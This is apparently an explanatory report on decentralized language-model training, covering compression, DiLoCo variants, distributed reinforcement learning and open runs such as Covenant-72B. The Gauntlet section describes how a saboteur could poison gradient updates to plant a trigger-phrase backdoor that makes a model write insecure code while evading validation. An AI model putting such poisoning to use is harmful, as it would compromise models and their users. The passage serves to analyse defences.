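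Janson and colleagues propose learning a separate subspace for each boundary during training. With 128 directions out of 1,024, learned subspaces captured about 80% of the activations' strength after subtracting the embeddings, while a fixed random one captured 36%. At four- to eightfold compression, the loss was at most about 2% higher than without compression. A second compression step doubled the savings, and the loss of the one-billion-parameter model rose by only 2–3%. But its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 44% to about 32%, close to random guessing. Either the benchmark runs were faulty or the model was seriously damaged in a way the loss didn't reflect.

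The difference between eightfold and hundredfold compression is decisive for consumer cards on home connections. With eightfold compression, sending the activations in Snewin's example would still take about 0.7 seconds, at least ten times as long as the computation. *ResBM* (2026) describes pipeline traffic as the main remaining bottleneck and proposes another architecture designed for slow pipelines.

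### Pipelines inside groups, DiLoCo between them

A pipeline can serve as one worker in a DiLoCo run. Ten thousand consumer cards training a 70-billion-parameter model, with one layer on each card, would form 125 workers. Grouping the cards this way makes the model fit and limits the quality lost from having many workers. Each stage needs to synchronize only with the same stage in other pipelines, so no machine handles the whole model's outer gradient.

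Obeidi and colleagues combined Pluralis's compression with SparseLoCo. They simulated eight workers, each a four-stage pipeline, with 50 local steps between exchanges. In one version, all the pipelines compressed their activations. In the other, half the workers were clusters connected well enough to skip compression. The table shows how much each version raised the loss of a 512-million-parameter model compared with SparseLoCo alone.

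| Activation compression | All workers compress | Half compress |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 96-fold | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 768-fold | 12.4% | 9.8% |

Mixing the two kinds of worker helps because all the compressed workers lose information in the same directions, so averaging their results does not restore it. The uncompressed workers supply some of what is missing. With mixed workers, averaging also moves the trainable part of the embeddings out of the subspace, so after each exchange the system moves whatever has left the subspace into the fixed part. Several of Pluralis's other restrictions were unnecessary in this setting. The modified AdamW and the changing subspace made no difference, and forcing the weights back into the subspace raised the loss.

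Obeidi and colleagues suggest using the time saved by faster communication for extra training, to make up for the lost quality. With 20% more text, the mixed version reached a loss of 2.75, close to the 2.73 of SparseLoCo alone. Adding 20% more text usually helps less than that, so the gain may not carry over to other runs. The penalty also seems to grow with model size. With eightfold compression in every worker, it was 2.3% at 178 million parameters, 3.8% at 512 million and 5.9% at one billion, although the largest run used different settings. DiLoCo's own penalty, by contrast, shrinks as models get larger.

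A separate simulation split a 70-billion-parameter model into four stages. With eightfold compression, the chips stayed busy more than 97% of the time over links of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. Each stage would hold 20 layers and take up about 280 GB of memory, so a participant would need at least four H100s or a dozen consumer cards with fast links between them.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from a China Mobile subsidiary and the start-up 0G, describes a much larger hybrid, used on a 107-billion-parameter model. The team had 160 Nvidia A800s, chips made for China to comply with US export controls. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model needs about 1,700 GB, while each server had only 320 GB. The workers took 125 local steps between exchanges, halved the size of the outer gradient with a low-rank summary and reduced its numbers from 16 bits to 4. Together, these measures cut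 traffic by a factor of 125 × 2 × 4 = 1,000. The workers also kept training during each exchange and applied its result one round late.

DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as data-parallel training over the same links. Its loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data-parallel training, a difference of almost 8% that Qi and colleagues call negligible. Turning off the adaptive compression reduced the loss to 4.02 and the speed to 1,168 tokens per second, so compression caused more than half of the difference in loss.

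The run was a short test of 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Software limited the speed between servers to simulate a 1 Gbps connection. Qi and colleagues describe the limit as applying to data-parallel traffic, so the activations may have travelled over faster links. In a later article, *DiLoCoX*, 0G calls the run a proof of concept and acknowledges that it did not use the real internet. At the time, the company had not released the model's weights and planned to train the model again with more data.

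At the reported speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 18 years. The chips ran at about 5% of their peak speed, compared with perhaps 30% in ordinary large runs. DiLoCoX shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but not that such a set-up could train a useful one.

### Different experts on different machines

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide the work. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Different machines can hold different experts and exchange the tokens' activations. This spreads the memory requirement across machines, but they still have to communicate at every step. Ryabinin and colleagues note that an earlier system of this kind needed connections of at least 1 Gbps.

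*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) combines expert splitting with local steps. Each machine trains only its own subset of the experts and, when the machines synchronize, sends only the parameters it has trained. It doesn't need gradients or running averages for the other experts, which saves 12 of the 16 bytes for each of their parameters, even if the machine keeps a copy of those experts to process its text. However, each expert learns only from the text on the machine that trains it. Every machine must also train the layers that all tokens share, so the method saves the most in models whose parameters are nearly all in the experts.

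## Training without waiting for slow or failed machines

DiLoCo workers train alone for many steps, but a round ends only when the last outer gradient arrives. If seven workers finish a round in 100 minutes and the eighth needs 118, the seven sit idle for 18 minutes every round. Long rounds reduce the effect of brief delays, because a worker that loses a few seconds on one step can make them up on another. They don't help when one worker's chips are always slower, and if a worker crashes and is down for an hour, the others lose an hour too. Streaming DiLoCo lets workers keep training while messages are in transit, but they still have to stay synchronized.

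In the original DiLoCo experiments, quality fell only slightly when half of the outer gradients were missing. This suggests that a system might continue training without the late ones.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, a team at Google published a version of DiLoCo built on this idea. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, workers never wait for each other, and a central synchronizer combines whatever they have ready. The synchronizer holds the shared parameters and the outer momentum. It does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

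The model is divided into 24 fragments, and one fragment is due at every step:

1. Each worker trains continuously on its own data. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of workers, the quorum, have reported. In most of Google's experiments the quorum was one.
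3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more workers can join. This is the grace window.
4. It collects the fragment from the workers that have reported, takes a weighted average of their outer gradients and applies the outer update.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the workers. Each one overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives and keeps training in the meantime.

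The grace window uses time that would otherwise be wasted. An exchange can take up to two training steps without delaying anything. With one-second steps, that allows two seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 0.3 seconds and the exchange takes 0.9, then 0.8 seconds are left, and the synchronizer can use part of that time to wait for stragglers.

The weights make slow workers count for less than fast ones. A worker's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its average tokens per step. Suppose worker A takes 24 steps of 1,000 tokens, worker B runs at half the speed and takes 12 steps of 1,000, and worker C has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of 500. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. B and C have processed the same amount of text, but C counts for half as much because its smaller batches gave noisier gradients.

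Google also changed how the workers' outer gradients are averaged. These gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, and the average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. With plain averaging, the update would therefore shrink as more workers took part. Google's method averages the lengths and directions separately, so the result keeps the typical length of its inputs. With 16 workers, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. Google also tried Iso-C, the merging method that helped Horoi and colleagues, but it did worse than plain averaging. One possible reason is that Google's workers merge a small part of the model at every step instead of the whole model once per round.

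A worker that drops out briefly catches up as new fragments arrive. One that is gone for a long time copies the parameters and AdamW's running averages from a healthy worker. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them when the transfer finishes. The other workers keep training throughout.

### A million simulated chips

Google tested the system by injecting artificial failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. Google compared the system with elastic data-parallel training, which drops the block of chips containing the fault and continues with the rest. Dropping a block stops the whole cluster for tens of seconds.

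The table shows the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training.

| | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 workers | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 workers | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 workers | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

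With 1.2 million chips, 100 days of useful training would take about 172 days with elastic data-parallel training and 114 with eight decoupled workers. Decoupling saves time because each worker has an eighth of the chips, so it fails an eighth as often, and a failure stops only that worker. The eight workers therefore lose the same share of time to failures as a single cluster of 150,000 chips.

These failures were simulated on about a thousand real chips. The team generated a list of failures for an imaginary cluster and replayed it during real training runs, shrinking the batch whenever the cluster would have lost chips. This is a fair test of how the learning algorithm copes with interruptions, but weaker evidence about how a million real chips would behave, because the simulation draws failures at random, whereas a software fault could hit many workers at once. Google chose the rate of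 one failure per chip per year arbitrarily and calls it aggressive. The first column is the better guide for clusters nearer the 100,000-chip size that Shilov describes, and it shows an advantage over elastic training of 98% to 88%. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports a wider gap of 88% to 27% because its baseline is data-parallel training without elasticity.

Model quality hardly changed. The next table gives average scores on seven text and seven image benchmarks, with eight decoupled workers. The averages for the smallest model are recalculated from its individual scores because the averages printed in the source do not match them.

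| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: decoupled | Images: data-parallel | Images: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion, no failures | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 5 billion, failures as with 1.2 million chips | 1 trillion | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

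The two methods perform about equally on text. On images, the decoupled models trailed by up to two points at all three sizes in the shorter runs, but the gap disappeared in the failure-free trillion-token run. Longer training seems to help, since the 2-billion-parameter decoupled model was slightly behind at 26 billion tokens but ahead on both sets of benchmarks at 1.3 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

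Google then gave all the trillion-token models the same light round of further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant. The decoupled models did worse on a test of knowledge (about 18 against 21) and better on school mathematics (35 without failures and 29 with them, against 24). Differences this large in opposite directions suggest that the tests are noisy and that small gaps in the table above don't mean much.

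### Borrowed and mismatched chips

Because workers can join and leave freely, a company can add idle chips, for instance at night. When Google tested this, four workers trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, and extra workers joined for half of the total computation. Every run used the same total compute, so extra workers should shorten the run without changing the model.

| Extra workers | Training time, data-parallel | Training time, decoupled |
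|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07× | 0.90× |
| 2 | 1.09× | 0.83× |
| 4 | 1.02× | 0.75× |
| 12 | 0.80× | 0.62× |

Data-parallel training got no faster until the number of workers had more than doubled, because it had to stop and copy the model to each new worker, and each exchange then took longer. The decoupled runs took as long as expected if adding workers caused no delay. With four extra workers, half the computation runs at normal speed and half at double speed, so the run takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the original time. Benchmark scores stayed about the same, and the loss was at most 0.23% higher.

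The same flexibility lets a company combine old and new chips. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight workers, four using one generation of its TPU AI chips and four using another. One generation was v5p. The other was v5e according to the paper's text, but v6e according to its results table and Douillard's announcement. The slowest workers were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random speed differences of another 10%.

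| Setting | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of 1, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window (middle row), the synchronizer usually updated the model from a single worker's results as soon as they came in, and the image score fell by almost a third. A short wait brought in results from enough of the other workers to restore the score, without leaving any chips idle.

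### Training over long distances

Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight workers spread across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. At each step, the workers exchanged about a 24th of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 8 gigabits, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send, compared with 38 to 96 seconds for the whole gradient. The run was about as fast as one with all the workers in the same data centre, and Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links.

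*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth. Conventional training can work well over long distances if the links are good enough. In NVIDIA's two-site test, a 340-billion-parameter model trained at over 96% of the single-site speed. Decoupled DiLoCo would still have the advantage of using cheap, shared connections and surviving the loss of a site. But Decoupled DiLoCo is much less suited to home internet. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and eight sites, keeping the chips 95% busy takes 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with outer gradients compressed to 4 bits. Compressing them to 2 bits raised the model's loss by 32%.

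### Gossip instead of a central exchange

Decoupled DiLoCo relies on a central synchronizer, and the usual all-reduce can break down if a single link fails. Gossip methods use neither. After each round, every worker averages its parameters with those of one or a few randomly chosen workers. If an exchange fails, those workers' parameters differ a little more until the next exchange.

Suppose four workers hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for a parameter. The average is 6, and the squared distances from it add up to 80. If the first worker averages its value with the second's, and the third with the fourth's, they end up with 2, 2, 10 and 10, and the total falls to 64. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth reduces it to 16. Pairing the first with the fourth and the second with the third gives all four workers 6, which reduces it to zero. Averaged over these three pairings,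 a third of the original total remains. With many workers, about half remains after each round, so repeated gossip brings their values together quickly, though usually without making them identical.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which Pluralis published in June 2026, uses this tolerance for disagreement to reduce waiting. When a round ends, each worker starts the next one immediately from its own updated parameters. The workers average those parameters in the background while they train. At the end of the round, each worker calculates its outer gradient, may average it with a partner's, and applies the result to the background average. It has to wait only for the exchange with its partner.

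The paper derives a bound on how far apart the workers can drift, under the simplifying assumption of plain SGD for both the local and the outer updates. The bound on their average squared distance is proportional to

F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the share of the squared distance that remains after the background averaging, and ρ₂ is the share that remains after the averaging that the workers wait for. Each is 0 if the averaging covers all workers and 1 if there is no averaging.

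| Background averaging | Averaging that workers wait for | F |
|---|---|---|
| None | All workers (ordinary DiLoCo) | 1 |
| All workers | Pairs | 1.5 to 2 |
| All workers | None | 2 |
| Pairs | Pairs | Above 2 |

The background averaging matters most. As ρ₁ approaches 1, F grows without limit unless the workers also synchronize fully at the end of each round. With full background averaging, they don't have to wait, and the bound is only twice DiLoCo's. In tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the chips spent much more time computing than with DiLoCo, and training progressed about as well or slightly less well.

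Two of the new set-ups still average over all workers, so they remove the waiting but not the global exchange. The set-up in the last row is closer to pure gossip. It resembles NoLoCo (Kolehmainen et al., 2025), a method that pairs workers at random for both kinds of averaging.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

All the methods described so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

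Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and this work divides easily because each machine can work independently. The machines send back text instead of gradients. Together, they send about 160 MB for a batch of 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token. Generating text also takes less memory than training. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB for its parameters at 16 bits, plus some working space, to generate text, and 512 GB to train with AdamW.

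The large transfers go from the trainer to the other machines, which need the latest parameters after each round of training. These machines can keep working while the parameters arrive if the trainer accepts attempts from a slightly outdated model. A correct solution is still worth learning from even if the current model would have written it differently. In a DiLoCo run, by contrast, a late message contains changes calculated for an older version of the parameters. In Prime Intellect's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts from a version up to four steps old produced the same learning curve as attempts from the current version.

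### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect then used this approach on a larger model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training runs in which volunteers' computers around the world ran a 32-billion-parameter model to generate attempts at problems. A cluster under the company's control did all the training, and the company's own servers distributed the parameters. The model started as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was trained on 259,000 mathematics questions and 26,000 programming tasks.

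For each round, the volunteers' machines produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Sending them the 62 GB of new parameters took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, enough checked attempts for the next round were ready 29 minutes later. The trainer needed about 21 minutes per round, so sending out a model and getting its attempts back took 43 minutes, or almost exactly two rounds. The trainer almost never had to wait, because it worked with attempts from a model two rounds old.

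The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. Part of the reason is that the method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail. The system discarded such problems and requested more until it had a full batch. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share of computing spent on attempts to grow as problems get harder and successes rarer.

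Since anyone could join, a participant might have tried to save money by running a smaller model or making up the results. Prime Intellect used several checks:

- **Right model.** While generating text, each machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A trusted machine ran the finished text through the correct model and compared fingerprints. It can process a whole text at once instead of token by token, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. Recording the fingerprints slowed the machines by about 1%.
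- **Right text.** A cheat could write the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprints. The large model would then give many of the chosen tokens very low probabilities, which the checker looked for.
- **No early stopping.** An attempt had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
- **No easy picks.** A formula based on the machine's address and the current step determined which problems it received, so participants could not choose the easy ones.

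The checker examined a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. A failed check led to expulsion and a financial penalty.

The system worked, but the model improved only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It barely changed on the 2025 AIME (64.8 to 64.9) and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. The team also rewarded the model for keeping to a requested length, but it did not learn to do so reliably. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement and, the team suspects, made further training less stable. These problems concern the training recipe, so the run is better evidence about scattered computing than about how much a model can gain from it.

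### Smaller updates and a trillion-parameter run

Later systems reduced the one large transfer that remained. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only about 1% of a model's parameters change from one reinforcement learning step to the next, because most changes are too small to alter a 16-bit number and disappear in rounding. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the new values and their positions would take up about 1 GB instead of 64 GB. At INTELLECT-2's transfer speed, sending them would take 13 seconds instead of 14 minutes. Unlike with top-k compression, the receiver gets exactly the new model. AuroraRL sends these updates from one training cluster to machines of several generations in different regions, which work with a model one step old.

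Copying parameters between nearby chips can also reduce waiting. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model with 16 chips training in one data centre and eight generating attempts in another. Only the first group of receiving chips fetched the parameters over the slow link between the sites, which took 2.5 seconds. The rest copied them from that group in 0.45 seconds. The generating chips spent up to 19 times less time waiting than when every group fetched its own copy.

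Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has since used scattered reinforcement learning for a far larger model. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and its training used AI chips in three regions, ordinary processors in four, and hundreds of thousands of virtual machines where the model could practise. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* quotes Cursor's Federico Cassano as saying the run covered three and sometimes four clusters around the world. Fireworks AI ran the machines that generated the attempts and sells this service, so it has an interest in making it look easy.

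The clusters received a new version of the model every five to ten minutes. In posts collected by PulseAugur, Fireworks AI says the full model is 1 TB, and that sending only the changes made the transfer about 20 times smaller and cut it to less than a minute. Moving 50 GB in a minute takes nearly 7 Gbps, which is routine between data centres but far beyond a home connection. Fireworks AI calls the task "a snapshot distribution problem, not an all-reduce problem" because each cluster downloads the same files from shared storage and needs no direct link to the trainer.

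Composer 2 involved one company using professional data centres, whereas INTELLECT-2 was open to strangers. An open network called grail combines small updates with outside participants. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how grail's participants generate attempts, validators check fingerprints of the model's activations much as in INTELLECT-2, and a central trainer updates the model.

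INTELLECT-2, AuroraRL and grail all keep the trainer in one place, which limits how far they can grow without a large cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest running several trainers and merging their models with DiLoCo, which they think could increase the compute available to such a run by another factor of ten. The researchers who built grail's update system have tested a similar method called PULSELoCo, in which several trainers exchange outer gradients, but grail itself does not use it.

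## Open training runs and how they handle strangers

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect could check its volunteers' work quickly, because running a finished text through a model is much faster than generating it. In pretraining, however, a participant sends an outer gradient, and the only way to confirm that it is exactly right is to repeat the training that produced it. Organisers of open pretraining runs have therefore either admitted only people they had approved or relied on indirect signs that a stranger's contribution helps the model.

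### The runs so far

The table lists the main runs in order, with compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all three models the same way.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | Method | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved; up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers | MMLU 32.7% |
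| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved | DeMo | MMLU 24.2% |
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Open; over 1,700 consumer-grade cards | Pipeline with compressed activations | Too short a run to judge |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open; about 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | SparseLoCo | MMLU 67.1% |
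| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open after screening; 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer cards, plus Pluralis's own | Pipeline with compressed activations | Loss close to a centralized run |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Open | The same, with direct links between stages | A systems test |

INTELLECT-1 applied DiLoCo to a model nine times larger than the one in OpenDiLoCo. Its servers, in five countries, trained independently for about 38 minutes between synchronizations, which took one to seven minutes. The servers spent 83% of the time computing when on different continents and 96% when all in the United States.

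Nous Research trained Consilience on its own network, Psyche, which uses a blockchain to coordinate the machines. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first stage of the run, which they describe as still in progress. The training data may partly explain the low scores, since it included code and web text in many languages, while the benchmarks are in English. Without a comparison run on the same data, nobody can tell whether the training method also contributed.

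Pluralis then tried much weaker machines in its Node0 run. Participants had ordinary graphics cards, and some had connections of only 80 Mbps. According to Snewin, machines dropped out so often that some could average their results with only a tenth of their peers. The system also sent work to newcomers first to measure their speed, so training slowed whenever slow machines came and went, until Pluralis moved newcomers to the back of the queue. The run processed only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual amount. The later 13-billion-parameter run was about as short, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes it as a test of new software.

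Pluralis-8B is the most complete run on consumer hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of computing power, that is 63% of the throughput of a server with eight H100s. The loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others, and quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

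Machines that joined Pluralis-8B partway through first had to catch up. Each machine held one of the model's seven stages, and every 20 steps the machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of its parameters, so it took 400 steps to average them all. A newcomer's downloaded copy was usually out of date by the time it arrived. The newcomer therefore spent its first 400 steps only receiving averages, until every parameter had been refreshed. It then processed text for another 100 steps to build up AdamW's running averages, but its own parameters were still left out of the averaging.

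### Covenant-72B

The largest of these runs took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a token called TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, each of which rewards a different kind of work. The start-up Covenant AI operated Subnet 3, called Templar, which was used for pretraining. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* dates the run's launch to 12 September 2025, and the company announced the finished model on 10 March 2026.

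In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange. They were computing 94.5% of the time, a higher share than in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times larger. This figure accounts only for the time taken by exchanges, not for how fast the chips ran during training. A participant's eight B200s processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, which works out to roughly a quarter of their peak speed.

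Each participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step. That is 12 times as many as in the experiments where using 64 workers greatly reduced quality, so noisy gradients were probably a much smaller problem here.

The run had other problems. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to fit in more training. The loss stopped improving after about 110,000 steps, and the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The machines that checked contributions sometimes ran out of memory, and participants then lost track of the current version of the model.

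The figure of 1.1 trillion tokens is also an estimate, because participants sent only outer gradients and could modify their software to process more text per round. Covenant AI says it usually noticed this and shortened the time allowed.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary data centres. Llama 2 is a 2023 model from Meta, and K2 is a 2024 model from LLM360, a project that publishes every detail of its training. Covenant-72B used about 13% less compute than K2 and 43% less than Llama 2. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

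| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

These results show that an open run can produce a working large model, but they don't rule out a loss of quality from scattered training. Covenant-72B learned mainly from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text from 2024 that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2. Its training finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions with answers. This better data could offset any quality lost to the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

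The version trained for conversation also had mixed results. It did better than the other two models at following instructions and on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 26.3% to K2's 19.1% and Llama 2's 10.7%. It did worse than both on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

Most of these benchmarks had become too easy for leading models well before March 2026. QwQ-32B, the starting point for INTELLECT-2, is less than half the size of Covenant-72B and a year older, yet it solved 77% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, which are harder than those in MATH. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. Grok 4, from 2025, took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that he thought people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He compared the roughly 160 chips used to train it with the tens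 or hundreds of thousands used for frontier models.

### How Gauntlet scores contributions

When participants earn tokens, some will try to earn them without doing the work. They can send random numbers, or download someone else's outer gradient and submit it as their own. A saboteur, who may not care about tokens, may send a poisoned update designed to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

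Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which works like this:

1. Each participant receives a share of the training text, trains on it and uploads a compressed outer gradient to online storage. The blockchain records where to find it.
2. A validator checks every submission quickly, for instance to confirm that the participant is online and has the current version of the model. Validators are participants who have deposited tokens on the blockchain.
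3. For some of the participants, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies that participant's outer gradient alone, and measures the loss again. The improvement is the LossScore.
4. The validator compares the improvement on the participant's own share of the text with the improvement on other text. If the outer gradient helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score.
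5. The results feed into a long-term ranking, because a single measurement on a small batch depends heavily on luck.
6. The validator combines the ranking with the quick checks and picks up to 20 submissions. Everyone downloads them, scales them to a typical size, averages them and updates the model.
7. The scores also determine how many tokens each participant earns.

Step 4 is meant to counter copying. Suppose Ann trains honestly, and her outer gradient lowers the loss by 0.010 on her own text and by 0.008 on other text. Bob copies it. Ann never used Bob's assigned text, so the copied gradient lowers the loss there by about 0.008 too, and he shows no advantage on the text he was supposed to train on. His score in any one round may be slightly positive or slightly negative by chance, but over many rounds Ann will rank higher.

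Random numbers fail the loss test because they don't improve the model. Scaling the submissions in step 6 stops anyone from dominating the average by sending very large values.

The checking leaves some work unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the validator used 16.9 submissions, so almost a third were wasted. Some of the unused submissions were probably copies or failed uploads. But others were probably honest work, because the organisers wanted more participants than they could use so that a replacement was always ready when someone dropped out.

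Gauntlet offers much less protection against a careful saboteur, who could train properly on the assigned text but add some examples that teach the model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The resulting outer gradient would improve the loss on ordinary text about as much as an honest contributor's, and the validator's small batches would almost certainly not contain the phrase. With 17 contributors, the saboteur controls only about 6% of each update, and the others' training might erase the behaviour. But the saboteur can repeat the attack every round, and nobody else is training the model to resist it.

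Covenant AI removed the need to approve participants, but the run still depended on a few central services. Participants have to trust the validator, which decides whose work counts. The validator with the largest deposit (or the most trusted one) also keeps the official copy of the model for latecomers. All the outer gradients passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

### Screening participants instead of their work

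Pluralis relies more on screening machines before they join. For Pluralis-8B, a central service called the Authorizer decided whether to admit each machine. According to Avraham and colleagues, such a service can check a machine's memory and connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it is running the official software unmodified. Everyone has to log in, so Pluralis can ban an individual or refuse to renew their credentials. Once admitted, machines check each other's credentials directly.

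None of these checks shows that a machine's calculations are correct. Participants control their own computers and may find a way to make altered software look official. Snewin called the similar check in Node0 a weak form of verification and said that Pluralis would eventually need to verify the work itself. Each machine also reports how many samples it has processed, which determines its weight in the average. Altered software that got past the Authorizer might be able to exaggerate that number.

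Splitting a model into stages also makes cheating harder to detect. In Covenant-72B, each participant sent a change to the whole model, and the validator could test each change separately. In Pluralis-8B, wrong activations from one machine corrupt the gradients of every other machine that handles the same text.

Pluralis limited the damage outsiders could do by keeping the most sensitive jobs for itself. Only its own machines ran the first and last stages and averaged the parameters, while outside machines could join only the stages in between. It kept the averaging to its own machines for reliability, because an outsider who left halfway through would have taken part of the result with them. This also keeps outsiders from falsifying the averages.

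### What happened to Covenant AI

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network. Three people formally share authority over upgrades, but Dare said Steeves made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused him of stopping token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

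TAO fell 15% within two hours. Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

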